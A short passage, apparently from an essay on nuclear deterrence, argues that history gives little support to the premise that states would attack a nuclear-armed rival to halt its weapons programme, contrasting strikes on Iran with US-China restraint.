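The premise that states would be willing to attack is the hardest to support from history. Israel and the United States struck Iran when it had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither has ever bombed the other's territory to stop a weapons programme.
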